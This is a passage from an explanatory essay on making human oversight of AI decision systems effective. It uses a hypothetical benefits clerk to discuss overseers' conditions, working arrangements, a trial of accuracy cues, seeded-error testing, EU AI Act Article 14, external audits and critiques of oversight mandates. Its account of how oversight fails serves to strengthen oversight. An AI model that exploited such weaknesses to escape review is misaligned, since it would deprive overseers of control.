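Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The clerk has it if clicking "disagree" stops the refusal, but not if the click only files a comment or her supervisor routinely reverses her decisions. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no such difference "pseudo-options".

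Between 2014 and 2019, employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change a category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. To help the fruit picker, the clerk has to see the dates on his payslips as well as the system's income figure, and know how the rules treat seasonal work. She doesn't need to know how the model works internally if she can see that it multiplied one month's wage by twelve.

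An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. She may lack it if she is badly short of sleep or her job is very dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles for so long without incident that any normal mind would wander. On this account, the clerk's lapse on her 180th file is partly due to a fault in the design of her job.

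An overseer with fitting intentions wants to prevent harm, while giving reasonable weight to other interests such as public spending. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported incomes and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) classes this as a failure of intentions because the staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system.

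An overseer needs all four conditions at once. A clearer explanation of the refusal doesn't help the fruit picker if the clerk's override has no effect, nor does a working override if the clerk never sees the payslips.

An effective overseer needs fitting intentions as well as the power, knowledge and self-control that philosophers usually require for moral responsibility. An office therefore can't fairly blame the clerk for a wrongful refusal that it gave her no real power to prevent. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result is about how responsible people felt, not how well they performed, but someone who believes her decision changes nothing has little reason to look closely.

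A weakness of the definition is that it requires "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different controls. The benefits office can use the conditions to find out what its clerk lacks, but it still has to measure how many wrongful refusals she catches.

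### Working arrangements and the evidence for them

Researchers and regulators have proposed many ways to create these conditions, but they have tested only some of them in experiments.

| Measure | In the benefits office | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per case | Minutes for each refusal | Mixed: extra time alone often hasn't improved accuracy |
| Practice on the system's mistakes | Training files include known wrongful refusals | Some experimental support |
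| Authority to refuse without penalty | Overrides don't count against the clerk's targets | Mainly case histories |
| Judging first | She records a verdict before seeing the proposal | People defer less, but the effect on accuracy is less certain |
| Accuracy and confidence cues | The screen marks doubtful proposals | One randomised trial with physicians |
| Fewer, weightier approvals | She reviews refusals, and clear awards go through | Fewer requests alone didn't help in one experiment |
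| Reversible decisions and a working stop | Payments continue during a dispute | Mainly engineering reasons, which drills can check |
| Separate review of the whole system | An analyst looks for patterns across cases | Mainly reasoning and case histories |

The fewer proposals a reviewer has to check, the more time she has for each. If the clerk has six hours a day to review 200 proposals, she can spend 108 seconds on each. If the office lets 150 clear awards through automatically, she has just over seven minutes for each of the 50 refusals. Some wrongful awards will then cost public money, but a wrongful refusal can leave someone without an income. The office also has to stop managers from filling the extra time with more cases.

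Seven minutes is enough time for a proper check, but it doesn't ensure that one happens. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who researched an AI system's answers for 20 minutes did no better on average than they would have done by copying the answers. Yan found that people who received fewer approval requests did not block more of the unrequested actions.

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. All the physicians in the 2025 trial of flawed ChatGPT advice had completed a 20-hour course, and the errors still misled them. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the average suggests. The EDPS recommends training that includes real failures of the system being overseen, and cites research in which such exposure reduced automation bias. The clerk, for example, would practise on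 files like the fruit picker's. The EDPS also wants trainers to tell overseers which kind of mistake matters more, and to give them criteria for cases that have no single correct answer.

A clerk's authority to refuse depends partly on how refusing affects her. Sterz and colleagues point out that making people account for their decisions can make them more attentive. But if the clerk has to write a report only when she overrides the system, she has a reason to approve. An office could avoid this by asking her for reasons in a random sample of her decisions, including approvals. It could also measure her on the quality of her reviews and make someone else responsible for the target for closing cases.

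*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops, adds that overseers should be able to see that their contribution matters. For the clerk, that could mean finding out what happened to the applicants whose refusals she overturned. Workshops are a good source of such ideas, but they don't show how many more errors she would catch.

Another measure is to have the clerk read the file and record her own verdict before she sees the system's proposal. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first. Recorded verdicts also let the office count how often the system changed the clerk's mind, and whether for better or worse. But she has to do the whole task herself, so the system saves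 her little time. That may be acceptable for decisions that could leave someone without an income, or for a sample of the rest.

The same study suggests that explanations are safer for experts than for other people. Explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats and found that explanations showing the AI's reasoning made physicians more accurate. A clerk who knows the benefit rules well might respond to explanations as the physicians did, and a temporary worker in her second week as the lay people did.

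### A trial of accuracy and confidence cues

Reviewers would save time if they knew which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors serious enough to matter for the patient.

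The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic general expectation
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families

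Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). A difference that large would be unusual if the cues had no effect, but the interval includes both a very small benefit and a large one.

If the whole improvement came from the three flawed recommendations, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. In the 2025 trial, flawed advice lowered the average score by 11.6 points, so cues that recovered 7.6 of those points would undo about two thirds of the loss. This comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer model and its cases may have been harder or easier.

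The physicians may simply have followed the traffic light, which is in effect a second opinion from three other models, rather than become more critical. In that case, the trial supports adding another automated check but provides little evidence about human judgment. The two explanations predict different results when the traffic light is wrong. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so the three models might approve an error ChatGPT made. A physician who had learned to rely on the colour would then have less reason to check than one who saw no cue.

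The researchers tested both cues together, so the overall result can't be used to tell which of them helped. The clerk can learn from general accuracy how often to expect a mistake, but only the individual rating could direct her to the fruit picker's file. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, a far higher share than most working systems would produce.

### Reversible decisions and a working stop

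Even a good reviewer will miss some errors, so the office can try to make them less harmful. It could keep paying an existing benefit for several weeks after proposing to end it, which gives the claimant time to object. A company could likewise delay its purchasing agent's payments by an hour. The delay helps only if someone can discover the mistake in that time, so the claimant needs a letter that explains the decision and the company needs someone to review pending payments.

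A stop button can cause harm if nobody has planned what happens after someone presses it. Switching off the benefits system, for example, shouldn't stop everyone's payments. A safer design would continue existing payments and send new applications to clerks. The office should rehearse the shutdown to find out how long it takes, whether the clerk on duty has permission to start it, and how many applications the staff can then handle by hand.

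The clerk also needs help to see problems that no individual file reveals. If ten clerks each overturn four refusals of seasonal workers in a month, each may think she has seen a few odd cases. An analyst who sees all 40 has good reason to suspect a fault in the system. Gaube and colleagues would call the clerk's work real-time oversight and the analyst's work systemic oversight. The clerk needs a way to report what she finds to the analyst, and the analyst needs the authority to have the system changed.

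Adding people can make responsibility less clear. When Gaube and colleagues used their planning template on a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second reviewer is less likely to copy a mistake if she judges the case without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The organisation still has to decide whose verdict counts when the reviewers disagree.

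### Measuring oversight with seeded errors

How often reviewers agree with a system doesn't show how carefully they check its recommendations. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure has the same limitation as approval rates for AI agents.

A more direct measure is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a reviewer's queue and see whether she catches them. Security staff who screen X-ray images already work with a version of this called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether she caught each one. In the benefits office, testers could write fictional applications with a wrong proposal attached, and the software would intercept the clerk's decision so that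 no letter went out.

If the clerk's true miss rate is *m*, her chance of catching all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *m* for which that chance is 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 300 seeded errors and no misses, the limit is 0.99%. The clerk's true miss rate is therefore probably below about 1%, provided the seeded errors resemble real ones. Even a few misses raise the limit considerably:

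| Misses in 300 seeded errors | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 10.0% | about 13% |

A perfect score is a demanding standard, since even a clerk who misses only one error in 200 has just a 22% chance of catching all 300 seeded errors. Most offices would first want to know roughly what share of errors their clerks catch, such as whether it is half or nine tenths, and 50 seeded errors are enough to tell those apart.

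Seeding errors more often shortens the test but makes its result less accurate. If the clerk reviews 50 refusals a day and testers add one seeded error a day, seeding 300 errors takes 300 working days. Adding ten a day would take six weeks, but at least a sixth of her cases would then contain a mistake. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the result would overstate the share of errors she normally catches.

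The office can get an answer faster by testing ten clerks together, giving each one error a day for 30 days, but the result is a miss rate for the whole group. If nine clerks caught every error and the tenth missed 15 of her 30, the group's miss rate would be only 5%. The tenth clerk's own results would show the problem, but for a clerk who missed none of her 30 errors, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be almost 10%.

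Choosing realistic errors is harder than the arithmetic. Successful appeals are one source, but they contain only mistakes that an applicant noticed and contested. Testers should add mistakes found by rechecking a random sample of files, including files that nobody complained about. They also have to avoid details that give the test away, such as a street that doesn't exist. If a file lacks the document that would reveal the mistake, testers should count a miss against the system's design, since no clerk could have caught it.

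The office also needs to count how often the clerk overturns correct proposals. Suppose that in spring she catches 70% of seeded errors and overturns 5% of correct refusals, and that in autumn she catches 80% and overturns 12%. Her *d′*, the signal detection theory measure of how well she tells right proposals from wrong ones, has fallen from about 2.2 to 2.0. She has become more willing to overturn proposals, but no better at judging which ones are wrong.

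Seeded errors can also test the arrangements around the clerk. Testers could give the same mistake to several clerks and see whether the analyst notices the pattern. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing different designs for oversight. For example, an office could randomly assign half of its clerks to judge each case before seeing the proposal, while the others see it immediately. After a few months, it would have experimental evidence from its own work about a measure that researchers have tested mainly on other people and tasks.

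### What Article 14 demands

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14(4), as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

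- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the role. The benefits office would be in breach if it gave the task to a clerk who wasn't allowed to override the system.

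Sterz and colleagues compared Article 14 with their four conditions. The article covers power and knowledge fairly well, but has almost nothing on intentions. It requires that the overseer be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention the input, although the clerk needs to see inputs such as the fruit picker's payslips. They also think it odd that the law names automation bias but no other bias, and leaves out exhaustion and motivation.

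Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate either. Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail, but a court could still find that an office that followed them lacked effective oversight. Langer and colleagues note an exception for systems that perform only a preparatory task, and ask how to interpret it. A system that recommends refusing someone's benefit would be hard to describe as only preparatory.

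None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
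| Systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The benefits system belongs to the first group. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. Many AI agents won't fall under these rules even after the delay ends, because the duties depend on what a system is for. For example, a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete files.

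The EDPS published its advice in September 2025, before the original date changed. The advice is much more specific than Article 14 about working conditions, though it doesn't interpret the law. Besides the measures already described, it recommends stable contracts and healthy hours for overseers. For decisions with serious consequences, it suggests considering models simple enough for people to follow directly, such as decision trees. It also advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it made the decisions itself. By that standard, the benefits office should assume that a proposal the clerk approves in three seconds carries the same risk as one nobody reviews.

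### Audits and outside evaluators

An organisation that tests its own oversight can plant errors that are easy to catch or withhold bad results. The EDPS therefore recommends regular external audits that examine the people as well as the software. Auditors would check how far overseers depend on the system's output, whether they have enough time, how many alerts they receive and whether they can safely disagree.

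The EDPS also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions and publish test results. Each overseer's mandate would be narrow, and people affected by a decision could challenge it in court. Rotation makes overseers less likely to become loyal to the company they check, but it also removes them once they have learned how the system fails.

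In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators, a closer form of outside scrutiny, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

The four conditions are a reasonable test of these pledges too. Evaluators who work inside a company could learn far more than auditors who read its reports. But they will have little causal power if they can only advise the company, and their intentions may be compromised if it can end their contract after an unwelcome finding. Their effectiveness therefore depends partly on whether they can publish their findings, report to a regulator or delay a release. A company can also withdraw a voluntary pledge, whereas an audit required by law, as in Illinois, doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

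### When nobody can meet the conditions

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement therefore gives politicians and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when the algorithm causes harm.

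In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score at sentencing, partly because they could still use their own discretion. That discretion offers defendants little protection if judges can't tell when a score is wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper version of the problem in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. As the EDPS quotes her, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." More time and better training can help a clerk who would recognise a wrongful refusal if she checked carefully, but not a reviewer who cannot independently tell whether the answer is right.

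Supporters of human oversight reply that removing the person would be worse. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight altogether and point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. A person can also respond to circumstances that the system's designers didn't anticipate. Even a mediocre reviewer prevents some harm, provided she doesn't introduce more mistakes than she corrects.

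The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Suppose the benefits system proposes 10,000 refusals, 500 of them wrong, and clerks correct 200 of those errors. Removing the clerks would raise the number of wrongful refusals from 300 to 500, which supports keeping them. But suppose clerks working without the system would have wrongly refused only 200 of the same applicants. Adopting the system has then led to 100 more wrongful refusals, even with review. If the promise of human review persuaded the office to adopt it, Green's objection holds even though the clerks correct some of the system's errors.

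Critics of human oversight can point to Robodebt, where staff formally responsible for checking debt notices didn't prevent widespread injustice. Supporters can answer that the staff were under pressure not to check properly, so the scheme shows what happens without real oversight.

When people can't oversee a system effectively, Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the promise of human review to justify the system.

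Supporters of oversight give a less definite answer. The EDPS says that oversight can't compensate for a defective system, and that systems should have safeguards that halt them in conditions they can't handle. Gaube and colleagues list what to do when effective oversight is impossible as an open question. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents.

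In the benefits office, the disagreement would matter most if seeded tests showed that clerks caught only 40% of wrongful refusals and no redesign improved on that. Under Green's approach, the office would have to stop relying on the clerks to justify automated refusals, and would probably have to stop using the system for refusals. A supporter of oversight could accept the same result but keep the clerks, limit the system to proposing awards, and have a person decide every possible refusal from the original documents.
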